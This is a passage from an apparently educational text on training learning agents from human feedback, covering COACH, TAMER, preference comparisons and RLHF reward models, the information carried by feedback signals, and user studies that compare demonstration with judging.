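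Participants said nothing about 30% of the actions, so the researchers also tested what silence means. They told half the participants that Pac-Man would treat silence as meaning it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would treat silence as meaning it could have done better. The first group's labels produced scores of 447 and 371, and the second group's produced 459 and 410, so the instructions alone noticeably affected how useful the labels were.

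Everyone in this study judged fixed recordings, so nobody saw a learner get better or worse in response to their feedback. This makes the groups easy to compare, but it leaves out the learner's response, which affects the feedback people give in live training.

### COACH: the press as a comparison with usual behaviour

Policy shaping assumes that an action is either right or wrong, regardless of what the learner has been doing lately. TAMER also predicts reward from the state and action alone, although Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues based a different algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on this suspicion.

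They propose that human feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and follows its usual policy afterwards. V(s) is the expected return if it follows its usual policy from state s onwards. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore positive when an action is better than what the learner normally does in that state.

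Suppose three turns at a junction lead to the water in 25, 21 and 19 moves, and each move costs 1. If the learner nearly always takes the 25-move route, the turn towards the 21-move route has an advantage of about 4, so the trainer should praise it. Once the learner has settled on the 19-move route, the same turn has an advantage of about −2, so the trainer should punish it. The turn towards the 19-move route then has an advantage of 0, so the trainer can stop praising it. Animal trainers deliberately reward a rough approximation only until the animal has improved on it, and they taper off rewards for behaviour the animal has mastered.

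Several earlier experiments had found that people give less feedback as training goes on, but those people might have been getting tired. Tiredness can't explain the results of the virtual-dog experiment, because every participant rated the crucial step at the same point in the session. They used a slider on which positive values stood for praise and treats, and negative values for scolding and a mild electric shock. Only the dogs that had behaved badly until then received positive ratings on average. The medians were even further apart than the averages, at 24 for those dogs, −23.5 for "alright" ones and −18 for "good" ones.

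The ratings don't fully match the advantage, though. A step that the dog always takes has an advantage of zero, so the "alright" dogs, which repeated what they had done before, should have received ratings near zero. Instead, their average rating was the lowest, although its difference from the "good" dogs' average was not statistically clear. Participants had seen examples of the better route and may have compared the dog's behaviour with that as well as with its own past. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

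If feedback does behave like the advantage, the learner can use it directly. Its policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after feedback f on action a in state s, COACH changes them by

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Positive feedback moves them in that direction, and negative feedback moves them in the opposite one. Suppose a robot has a preference score for each of four moves, and the scores currently give each move a probability of 0.25. With α = 0.4, one "good" raises the probability of the move it just made to 0.33, and one "bad" lowers it to 0.18. If the trainer says nothing, f = 0 and the probabilities stay the same.

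This is the usual formula for improving a policy by gradient steps, with the trainer's feedback in place of a computed advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues can therefore use a known result. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. The trainer can't see the learner's probabilities and has to estimate them by watching it act. In COACH, as in TAMER, the trainer has to consider an action's future consequences, because the advantage already includes them.

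COACH also has to account for the trainer's delay, so it assigns each press to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It then spreads the press over the actions before that one, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per step. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds and used λ = 0.95 for ordinary presses, so an action taken a second before the assigned one got about a fifth of the weight. A special press worth +4 used λ = 0.9999, which let the trainer reward a long sequence at once.

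The trainer used this press in a technique borrowed from animal training. They taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then rewarded the whole journey. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

### When the algorithm misreads the press

The same robot showed one way TAMER can go wrong. The trainer wanted it to stay still whenever the ball was in view and to drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used many rapid presses, which added up to a large reward, to teach it to stay, and then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single press of approval, it drove forward.

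Praise can lower an action's ranking if it is smaller than the model Ĥ predicted. Suppose Ĥ predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. If the trainer gives staying a reward of 1, the learner lowers its prediction for staying. Once that prediction falls below 3, driving forward ranks higher. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive reward makes the action more likely.

MacGlashan and colleagues report that COACH learned all five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER failed to learn the two that combined simpler behaviours. One author did all the training, using methods that suit COACH, so the results don't tell us how the two would compare with ordinary users as trainers. They do show that TAMER can unlearn a behaviour because the trainer praised it too mildly.

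Suppose a trainer presses "good" three times for the turn to the 21-move route while the learner is still taking 25 moves, then presses "bad" three times for the same turn after the learner has discovered the 19-move route. In policy shaping, Δ returns to 0 and the turn is back at even odds. TAMER's prediction rises and then falls, with the recent presses counting for more. COACH first makes the turn more likely and then less likely, which is what this trainer wanted. Policy shaping and TAMER are better suited to a trainer who always gives the same action the same verdict. With that trainer, COACH has a drawback, because continued praise for a merely acceptable action keeps making it more likely.

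In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues report that MacGlashan and colleagues ran the algorithms on simulated feedback and found that convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched the algorithm's assumption. They add that the kind of feedback people give may vary with the task, the person and the instructions. No single interpretation of feedback is therefore likely to be correct for everyone.

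Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images, and taught agents simple tasks in the video game Minecraft in 10 to 15 minutes. In theory, the learner should choose actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities its policy gives them. They had it always take the most probable action, which weakens the mathematical justification, because a trainer finds it hard to judge an agent that keeps switching between behaviours.

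### Preference comparisons

If people judge behaviour against a baseline that shifts as they watch, one solution is a preference comparison, which shows them the baseline by putting two recordings of the learner, or two answers from a language model, side by side. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list this as an advantage over absolute ratings and add that most people find comparing easier than rating.

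The usual way to learn from these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each recording τ has a hidden score R(τ), and that the probability of preferring one to another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

If each move through the maze lowers the score by 1, a run of 21 moves scores 2 points higher than a run of 23. Under the model, the trainer then prefers the shorter run with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. A difference of 4 raises this to 0.98, and equal scores give 0.5. The model therefore predicts that people will contradict themselves often when two runs are about equally good, and seldom when one is much better.

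Researchers fit the reward model, usually a neural network, by choosing the parameters that make the trainer's choices most probable, as in behavioural cloning. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the preferred run 2 points higher than the other, but 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower, so the fit concentrates on the pairs the model has ranked wrongly. For a robot, the score of a run is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. The trainer never says which step made the difference, so the program has to infer this from many comparisons.

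Comparisons can't show whether a run is good in absolute terms, because adding 100 to the score of every run changes no probability. Both options may be poor. The scale of the scores comes from how consistent people are, and halving every score would lower the probability in the example from 0.88 to 0.73. Many interfaces also let people say that two options are equally good or can't be compared. Researchers usually enter a tie as a probability of one half for each option, and they drop pairs that can't be compared.

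Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces programmed reward with the fitted reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a loop with two phases. In the first, the program shows people pairs of recordings and uses their choices to update the reward model. In the second, it trains the policy against that model with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike TAMER's learner, the policy usually aims to maximise the sum of future rewards, so the algorithm looks ahead instead of the trainer. The trainer also doesn't have to watch continuously, because the reward model scores the behaviour that no person sees.

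This saves a lot of human effort. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Christiano and others in 2017, in which people compared clips one or two seconds long and gave as little as one piece of feedback per hundred actions the agent took. The program selected the pairs of clips for which the predictions of several copies of the reward model differed most. Arumugam and colleagues object that such agents still took millions of steps to learn some tasks, far more than a person could watch live. For language models, the same formula applies to answers to a prompt instead of recordings.

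Kaufmann and colleagues identify several weaknesses in learning from comparisons. People can compare two runs only if the runs are reasonably similar, which makes comparison difficult when each starts in a different place or has a different goal. Each choice also provides so little information that the model may reward the wrong feature. If the better runs in the data also happened to be filmed in daylight, the model might learn to reward daylight. Finally, researchers fit the model to rank whole recordings but then use it to train a policy, and a model that ranks well can still produce a poor policy.

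### How much one signal can carry

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a learner has no idea which of four moves the trainer will make, seeing the move provides log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A press of "good" or "bad" has only two possible values, so it provides at most 1 bit on average. The same limit applies to a choice between two recordings, however long they are.

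Suppose exactly one of the four moves is right, and an error-free trainer judges a move the learner picked at random. One time in four, the trainer says "good", which gives the learner the full 2 bits needed to identify the right move. Three times in four, the trainer says "bad", which rules out one move and gives the learner 0.42 bits. The average is 0.81 bits. The learner needs 2.25 judgments on average to be certain of the right move, but only one demonstration.

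The gap grows with the number of actions. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 can provide up to 16 bits, so a 100-token example answer can provide up to 1,600, while a comparison of two such answers still provides at most 1. Real signals carry much less than these limits. If the learner already gives the trainer's next move a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the demonstration provides about 0.24 bits on average. Noise also reduces the information in a judgement. A label that is right 80% of the time, on an action with even odds, provides 0.28 bits. A slider or a choice of several keys raises the limit, but only helps if people use the extra values consistently.

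The number of bits also doesn't show whether they concern the situations that matter. A perfect run through the maze provides up to 38 bits, all about the 19 cells on the route. If the robot slips off that route, one press of "bad" in an unfamiliar cell may be more useful than another perfect run. The trainer judges the states the learner reaches, which is where behavioural cloning tends to go wrong.

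### Both signals as choices

Demonstrations and judgements fit into one formula if the trainer is always choosing from a set of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, develop this idea. They assume that the trainer has some reward r in mind and tends to choose options that do well under it:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ the trainer could have chosen. ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, and Jeon and colleagues call this link *grounding*. β measures how reliably the trainer picks the better option. At β = 0 the trainer chooses at random, and as β grows the trainer gets closer to always choosing the best option.

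| Signal | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every run the trainer could have shown | That run |
| Preference comparison | The two recordings | That recording |
| "Good" or "bad" | The two keys | "Good": the run the learner just made. "Bad": the run the trainer expected |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Off: the run so far, then standing still. On: the run the robot was going to make |

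With two recordings and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For a press, it compares the learner's run with the trainer's expectation. If the robot takes 23 moves, the probability of "good" is 0.88 when the trainer expected 25 and 0.12 when the trainer expected 21. This matches the main result with the virtual dogs, which Jeon and colleagues cite as their reason for grounding "bad" in what the trainer expected. Their reading is close to COACH's, but applies to whole runs instead of single actions.

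In practice, this lets a learner combine different signals by multiplying their probabilities. In the earlier example, the trainer steered the robot along the 23-move dry route instead of the 19-move route through one wet cell. Before seeing this demonstration, the learner might assign equal probability to wet-cell penalties of 5 and 10. If these were the only two routes and β = 1, a trainer with a penalty of 5 would choose the dry route with probability 0.73, and a trainer with a penalty of 10 would choose it with probability 0.998. The demonstration therefore raises the probability that the penalty is 10 from 0.5 to only 0.58.

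Now the learner asks for a comparison in the altered maze, where staying dry takes 27 moves. The trainer would choose the dry route 5% of the time if the penalty were 5, and 88% of the time if it were 10. If the trainer chooses the dry route, the probability that the penalty is 10 rises to 0.96. A well-chosen comparison can therefore nearly settle a question the demonstration left open, even though it carries at most 1 bit.

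Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on 25-by-25 grids, where the program could choose which kind of signal to request next. Demonstrations were better at the start, when the program knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate. Using both gave a more accurate result than demonstrations alone, and reached it in fewer requests than comparisons alone. The simulated person never made a mistake and cared about only three features, so the best point to switch could be quite different with a real trainer.

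The learner also has to know which options the trainer was choosing from, and for most signals nobody writes them down. The run a trainer expected, for example, exists only in their head. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can lead to a wrong conclusion about the reward. In a demonstration, the options should include only runs the trainer was able to carry out. If a trainer took the dry route because the short route through water was too difficult to steer, a learner that counted the short route as an option would infer a dislike of water that the trainer doesn't have.

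## The first side-by-side experiment

In theory, a demonstrated move carries more information than a press of "good" or "bad", but real people may steer clumsily or misjudge what they see, so theory doesn't settle which method works better with them. In 2011, Knox and colleagues had 16 undergraduates teach the same two tasks using both methods, as a pilot for a larger experiment. They knew of no earlier research comparing ways of teaching such learners.

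### Seven predictions

The researchers expected demonstration to have three advantages and feedback to have four.

| Method | Predicted advantage | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Better learning | The trainer supplies the action, while feedback covers only the one action the learner chose |
| Demonstration | Better early episodes | A person is in control, instead of a learner that knows nothing yet |
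| Demonstration | Familiar controls | Many people have played video games |
| Feedback | One interface for every task | Two keys are enough anywhere, while steering controls must suit the task, and some robots have too many joints to steer |
| Feedback | Less task expertise | A person can see that an action turned out well without knowing the best one |
| Feedback | Lower mental load | Judging probably takes less of a person's attention than steering |
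| Feedback | Learned behaviour visible during teaching | The trainer can respond to the learner's current weaknesses |

The predictions about expertise and mental load were older than the pilot. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, had argued that few people are experts but "everyone's a critic". In their paper on TAMER, Knox and Stone gave the example of flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert. They thought someone who couldn't fly it should still be able to train an agent to fly it, as long as they could judge the flying. Neither paper tested this by comparing training by reward with training by demonstration.

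Knox and colleagues also hypothesized, more generally, that the better method would depend on the situation, including how well the trainer knew the controls and the task and how serious early failures would be.

### Sixteen students, two tasks

The students were taking a first-semester computer science course, and some were majoring in other subjects. They all began with Cart Pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. An episode ended after 300 time steps if the pole was still up. They then moved on to Mountain Car, which involves rocking a weak car out of a valley, with a limit of 500 steps. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided which method a student used first. Students practised each method before the session that counted.

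To demonstrate, students steered with the keyboard, and the cart or car kept repeating the last action until they pressed another key. To give feedback, they pressed one key to reward and another to punish, and faster pressing counted as stronger feedback. The instructions warned them not to reward or punish something they expected before it happened.

Both learners used *k-nearest neighbours*, a method that bases its output for a new situation on the k most similar recorded situations. Suppose k is 3 and the car is rolling left. If the trainer accelerated left in two of the three most similar situations and right in the third, a simple version of the demonstration learner accelerates left. The feedback learner, which used TAMER, predicts the trainer's feedback from similar situations in the same way. Using the same technique for both makes it less likely that differences between the algorithms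 explain the results.

The two methods still produced different amounts of data. Because actions continued until the student changed them, one key press while steering could produce dozens of recorded examples, while a press of the reward key applied only to what the learner had just done. The extra data probably helped demonstration, although producing more data is also a real advantage of demonstration over reward.

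The researchers recorded online scores throughout. After every teaching episode, they also froze the learned policy and ran it alone for 1,000 episodes to get its offline score.

### Demonstration came out ahead

Demonstration did better in both tasks, online and offline. It was ahead so consistently that the researchers couldn't tell whether it had a special advantage in the early episodes.

The online score for demonstration is the student's own, so the results also show how the learners compared with their trainers. Policies learned from demonstration did no better than the demonstrations, and policies learned from feedback did worse than those learned from demonstration. Feedback may allow a learner to surpass its trainer, but on average neither method produced policies that outperformed the students on either task.

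The gap between the methods nearly disappeared when the researchers compared only the sessions in which each method came second. Feedback did better in both tasks when the student had already taught by demonstration. Demonstration did slightly better in Mountain Car when it came second, but considerably worse in Cart Pole.

This matters because the coin tosses produced very uneven groups. Feedback came first for 14 of the 16 students in Cart Pole and for 9 of the 13 in Mountain Car, where the researchers dropped three students who didn't finish. Suppose the two methods were equally good and everyone did 20 points better the second time they taught a task. In Cart Pole, practice would add an average of 17.5 points to demonstration and only 2.5 to feedback, so demonstration would appear 15 points better.

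In Cart Pole, demonstration did worse when it came second, which doesn't fit this simple explanation. But only two students demonstrated first, and they were also the only two who gave feedback second. If those two happened to be good at the game, demonstration would look better when it came first and feedback would look better when it came second, which is the pattern the researchers found. The Mountain Car results are somewhat better evidence that order matters, but only four students demonstrated first there.

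### Instructions and preparation

After 11 students had finished, the researchers began telling the remaining five to give feedback often. Feedback then produced better policies in both tasks. So did demonstration, although the advice had nothing to do with it, and Knox and colleagues did not explain why. The last five students may have been better at the tasks, in which case the advice might have made little difference.

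The researchers also compared the pilot's results with the Mountain Car data from the original TAMER experiment, for which they had prepared the trainers more thoroughly and announced high scores to encourage competition. The online scores for feedback in that experiment were much closer to the pilot's scores for demonstration, though still lower. The researchers didn't have the earlier offline scores available. Because the two experiments differed in several ways, the comparison can't show which change helped.

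From these results, Knox and colleagues tentatively concluded that people need more preparation to teach by feedback than by demonstration. They added that a small amount of preparation might be enough, if it helps feedback much more than it helps demonstration. Steering felt like playing a video game, which most computer science students have done a lot, while the feedback keys were simpler but unfamiliar. People who have played fewer video games might find less difference between the two interfaces.

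### Scores during teaching and afterwards

In Mountain Car, policies learned from feedback scored about the same when they ran alone as they had during teaching. Policies learned from demonstration consistently did much worse than the demonstrations. The researchers had expected this difference because only the feedback learner uses its learned policy while the trainer watches.

In Cart Pole, the differences between the online and offline scores were similar in size for the two methods but went in opposite directions. Policies learned from demonstration again did worse than the demonstrations, but policies learned from feedback did better alone than they had during teaching. One possible reason is that the policy tested after an episode had learned from all of that episode's feedback, while the learner had only part of it during the episode. Knox and colleagues point out that this can't be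 the whole explanation, because the next teaching episode should then have shown the same improvement, and it didn't.

They describe the difference between the two scores as an error in what the trainer would expect from watching. By that measure, feedback led to more accurate expectations only in Mountain Car, so their prediction was partly right. The direction of the error also matters, because a trainer who expects too little may spend a few extra minutes teaching, while one who expects too much may put a poor policy to use.

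### Two kinds of task knowledge

Knox and colleagues had predicted that feedback would require less expertise. After the pilot, they recommended that trainers be able to do a new task themselves, or at least see someone do it well, before teaching it by feedback. They acknowledged that this seemed to contradict their prediction.

Mountain Car shows why they changed their minds. A student at the controls can try driving straight up to the goal, watch the car stall, and soon discover that it has to back up the opposite hill first. A student giving feedback who doesn't know this may punish the learner when the car rolls away from the goal, even though it needs to do that. This student can still discover the strategy, but only by getting the learner to try it.

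The researchers didn't fully abandon the prediction, because they suspected that "expertise" covers two kinds of knowledge. One is knowing which sequences of situations are good, such as backing up the hill before driving toward the goal, and feedback may require more of this than demonstration does. The other is knowing what each action will cause, and feedback may require less of it. Someone watching a robot arm with many joints can see that the hand has moved closer to a cup without knowing which motor commands moved it, but they would need to know those commands to steer the arm there themselves.

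In the pilot's tasks, the effects of actions were easy to learn, because one key pushed left and another pushed right. Giving feedback requires less of this knowledge than demonstrating does, but that advantage had little chance to matter here. The pilot is evidence against the claim that anyone can judge a task they don't understand, but it provides very little evidence about machines that are hard to control.

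But simple controls didn't make the tasks easy to perform. The average Cart Pole scores in the published graphs stay below 100, while keeping the pole up for a whole episode would earn 300 under the usual scoring of one point per time step. The students' demonstrations therefore seem to have been far from perfect, yet they taught the learner more than the students' feedback did.

### How much weight the pilot can bear

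Knox and colleagues ran no significance tests because they considered the sample too small. They also changed the instructions partway through. Everyone taught Cart Pole before Mountain Car, so differences between the tasks could partly reflect practice or tiredness. The three students missing from the Mountain Car results may have been those who struggled most.

Each student used both methods, so the overall result can't come from one group having better teachers. But experience with one method could affect results with the other, so the uneven order is a serious problem. The researchers thought it naive to conclude that either method was better in general.

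The researchers planned a larger study with equal groups and better-prepared trainers. They wanted tasks on which the two methods were closely matched, so that changing one factor, such as the amount of preparation, could change which method did better. This would show when to use each method, rather than just which did better overall.

### The larger study and later comparisons

Knox and colleagues don't appear to have published the larger study. The abstract of Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, lists two experiments on trainers, but neither compares feedback with demonstration. One changed how trainers perceived their role, and the other had the learner misbehave on purpose. The abstract also repeats the claim that people can train agents without knowing in detail how to do the task themselves.

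A year later, Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, were still only speculating that giving feedback takes less expertise and mental effort than demonstrating. They expected feedback to complement demonstration, not replace it. They also noted that myopic learners have the drawback that the trainer has to communicate the right behaviour in every context. A learner that looked ahead could instead learn from feedback on outcomes, such as reaching the goal. The pilot's feedback learner was myopic, so its trainers may have needed some of their knowledge because of TAMER, not because judging always requires it. A trainer who only had to recognise that the car had reached the goal, for example, wouldn't need to know that it should back up first.

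Toris, Suay and Chernova (2012) later compared related methods in *A practical comparison of three robot learning from demonstration algorithms*, in which people taught a robot using three algorithms. Participants preferred controlling the robot directly to giving feedback on past actions. The best policies on most measures came from an algorithm that requests an action from the trainer when its confidence is low and also accepts corrections. This agrees with the pilot's main result, but the algorithms differed in much more than the kind of teaching, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of teaching method.

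Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, used Mountain Car again, with 20 students. Ten judged the car's last action, and ten recommended its next one. Recommending is not quite the same as demonstrating, because the learner chose its own action whenever the student pressed nothing. But the learner kept moving under its own policy in both groups, which removed one of the pilot's complications.

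The students who recommended actions were more accurate than the judges and gave advice almost twice as often. Ignorance of the best strategy can't easily explain the difference, because every student heard it before starting. A student who recommended an action only had to apply the strategy, while a judge also had to notice which action the car took, and each student had about half a second per step.

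One result suggested an advantage for judging. Before they began teaching, the judges rated their understanding of the task higher than the other group did, although the explanations given to the two groups differed only in how to interact with the learner. Bignold and colleagues suggest that judging may be easier to understand, but the statistical support is weak, with a p-value of 0.054 from two groups of ten. They also set the significance threshold for the questionnaire results at 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of another difference they report as significant, in how well students thought the learner followed their advice.

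## What the trainer must know: performing and judging

Knox and colleagues expected feedback to take less expertise than demonstration. After their pilot, they suspected that this was true of knowledge of the controls but not of knowledge of the task. The original claim is still common, and there is a reasonable argument for it. A person can train a machine to do something they can't do themselves if:

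1. they know what they want well enough to recognise it;
2. what they see of the learner's behaviour shows whether it succeeded;
3. recognising success takes less skill or effort than achieving it;
4. the learner can find a way to succeed from the verdicts alone.

A backflip meets the first three conditions. Most people can't do one, and almost nobody could steer a simulated robot through one joint by joint, but anyone can see whether the robot turned over in the air and landed on its feet. Reaching for a cup with a many-jointed robot arm meets these conditions too.

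A robot that starts out twitching on the floor won't produce a backflip for the trainer to reward, so the trainer has to reward attempts that fall short, and needs some idea of which ones are steps toward a backflip. Rewarding whatever looks closest to the goal often works, but in Mountain Car it teaches the learner to drive straight at a slope it can't climb without first backing up to gain speed.

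In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues base their plan for training with reward models on the assumption that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. "Easier" can mean that evaluation takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights.

Judging outcomes differs from giving the kinds of feedback that TAMER and COACH expect, which Leike and colleagues group with demonstrations because both require the user to know roughly what the best behaviour is. A trainer who judges only the outcome leaves the learner to work out which actions led to it, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

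Their example of a brilliant machine solution is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match. No human would have recommended it, and it turned the game in the program's favour. A trainer judging move by move would probably have pressed "bad", while a trainer who only had to report who won would have rewarded the program correctly without needing to play well.

The argument is therefore much stronger for judging results than for judging actions. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about robots that have many joints and whose bodies are unlike ours. People find it hard to control these robots and also to tell whether a particular action was good, so asking which of two whole behaviours they prefer is more natural.

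### The effort of showing and judging

Knox and Stone also guessed that feedback takes less mental effort than demonstration. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested this with 144 people recruited online, aged 18 to 70. Half of them worked on landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags, and the other half on one-word captions for photographs. Everyone taught in four ways:

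- *Showing*: flying the lander with four keys, or typing a caption.
- *Rating*: giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a flight or a caption.
- *Comparing*: choosing the better of two flights or captions.
- *Picking out the good part*: marking the best stretch of a flight, or the parts of the photograph that best justified a caption.

While they worked, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions suggest that the main task is taking more attention. After each kind of teaching, participants rated its mental effort on a nine-point scale.

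| Measure | Lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the circle | Slower when showing than when rating | Fastest when picking out the good part |
| Reported effort | Highest for picking out the good part; higher for comparing than for rating | Highest for picking out the good part |
| Time per question | Longest for picking out the good part; longer for comparing than for showing or rating | Longest for picking out the good part |
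| Confidence in the answer | Higher for showing and rating than for the other two | Highest for showing, then rating |
| Order of preference | Showing, comparing, rating, picking out | Rating, comparing, showing, picking out |

Showing and rating were both among the easiest methods. The only sign that showing took more effort was a slower reaction time with the lander, and participants didn't report a clear difference in effort. They still preferred flying the lander to every kind of judging. Koppol and colleagues had expected a method to become more taxing as the number of possible responses grew. A ten-step flight with four controls allows more than a million sequences of key presses, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating allows two responses. The researchers suggest that showing was still easy because people take mental shortcuts and don't consider every possible flight.

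The two measures of effort disagreed about the task of picking out the good part of a caption's photograph. Participants found this task the hardest, yet they reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. Koppol and colleagues point out that the task also took the longest, which gave people more chances to respond to the circle. Reaction time may therefore be a poor measure of effort here, but other unknown factors could also have affected how hard the task felt.

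Participants who picked out the good part of a flight were doing credit assignment themselves, and they disliked it on nearly every measure. A TAMER trainer does something similar when timing each press to a particular action. Participants in this study gave each rating after a whole flight, so the finding that rating was easy may not apply to judging every move as it happens.

The study also trained no learner. It shows how demanding the methods felt and how long they took, but an easy method may produce poor data. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 141 papers and identifies seven qualities of human feedback, treating how easy it is to give and how informative it is as separate qualities.

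### Some of the skill lies in the controls

How much skill a demonstration takes depends partly on the controls. A person who can wrap a cable around a post by hand may still be unable to make a robot do it. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people demonstrated three tasks to a robot arm: putting a peg in a bowl, touching a measuring point with a probe, and wrapping a cable around a fixture. Participants first did the tasks with one hand, then demonstrated them by pushing the arm around, using a joystick, and making hand gestures in front of a sensor. The robot replayed each recording, usually at least three times.

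| | Pushing the arm | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg: successful replays | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Probe: successful replays | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Cable: successful replays | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| Average length of a cable demonstration | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 1.71 | 3.86 | 3.71 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 7 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 3.00 |

Pushing the arm was the fastest method for every task, and all the participants called it the easiest. The joystick worked best for the peg, which required little turning of the wrist. With only eight participants, the smaller differences in success could easily be due to chance, but the difference in time for the cable is large.

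Most failed replays came from slipping grasps, poor alignment and similar errors, and few came from misunderstanding the goal. The participants knew what they wanted and could presumably have seen that the probe had missed. Judging should help most in this situation, although nobody in the study judged anything, and the robot only replayed recordings without learning a policy.

If Knox and colleagues' pilot had used a complicated arm instead of a cart, demonstration would probably have looked much harder when trainers steered the arm by keyboard, and easier again when they pushed it.

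### Ten minutes with a humanoid robot

Suay (2016) gives a fuller account of the robot study by Toris and colleagues. Thirty-one people, 11 of them with no background in robotics, taught Nao, a small humanoid robot, to clear crawling toy bugs from a table. The robot could pick up a bug, sweep one towards the pickup spot, or wait. Each person spent ten minutes on each of three teaching methods: giving rewards, with the option of narrowing the robot's next choice; moving the robot's arms through the task; and choosing actions for the robot when it asked for help, or correcting what it had just done.

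The people giving rewards praised most correct actions and punished most incorrect ones, as the algorithm assumed, but their robots learned little. The best one learned the right action in only about 22% of the situations it could meet. Each pickup took about nine seconds and each sweep about five, so ten minutes allowed at most about 67 pickups or 120 sweeps. The program also had to learn about each of 100 regions of the camera image separately. Many participants saw no improvement until near the end, and some stopped giving rewards or changed how they gave them.

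Participants found moving the arms easy, but none of them managed to teach the sweep that way. The algorithm treated what happened before an action as a condition for carrying it out, and bugs kept wandering into view during demonstrations. An expert who understood this moved the bugs by hand and taught the task with two demonstrations.

The researchers could teach the task within ten minutes using any of the methods. The participants lacked mainly an understanding of how the learner worked. Giving rewards required the least understanding but a lot of patience. The comparison isn't entirely fair to rewards, because the most successful algorithm, which learned from chosen and corrected actions, could also extend what it learned to nearby situations.

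A little instruction can make training with rewards faster. In another experiment, Suay taught the robot to sort objects, either with rewards alone or with rewards and hints that limited its next action. The hints cut training time from 18 to 14 minutes in a simple version of the task and from 55 to 31 minutes in a version with more situations to tell apart. Each figure is the average of three runs with one expert teacher. The results fit Bignold and colleagues' finding that students who recommended the car's next action were more accurate than students who judged its last one.

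In all these experiments, untrained people could at least attempt the task within minutes. On such tasks, judging was at best slightly easier than demonstrating and could take much longer. The argument for judging is strongest for tasks the trainer can't do at all, but the evidence there comes mainly from examples and from experiments with language models.

### Checking and doing

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to do. Solving a puzzle may take an hour, but checking a finished one only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, while checking whether it works is quick.

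People often support this intuition with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, though no one has proved it. If they are, some proofs are easy to check but hard to find.

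Settling whether P equals NP wouldn't tell us whether checking is easier than solving in general, because NP includes only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Similarly, looking only at multiple-choice tests wouldn't tell us whether exams in general are easy to mark.

Some tasks are harder to check than to perform. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. A computer can also multiply two large prime numbers in a moment, but confirming from the result alone that it is the product of exactly two primes may require factoring it, which takes far longer.

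One reply is that nobody has to accept work they can't check. If a program is too tangled for you to see whether it stops, you can ask for a simpler one. If someone says that a number is the product of two primes, you can ask for the primes. Leike and colleagues recognise yes-or-no questions as an exception to their assumption, since checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question. They similarly argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

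Sending work back is a good defence against muddled answers, but a weaker one when training rewards answers for looking right, because a flawed answer may then look clear and give no reason to send it back.

Checking is especially hard when a requirement covers everything that could happen. A visitor to the website can see that the photographs load, but has no way to check that no attacker will ever be able to steal the passwords. Even after a thousand failed attacks, the next one could succeed and show that the site is unsafe.

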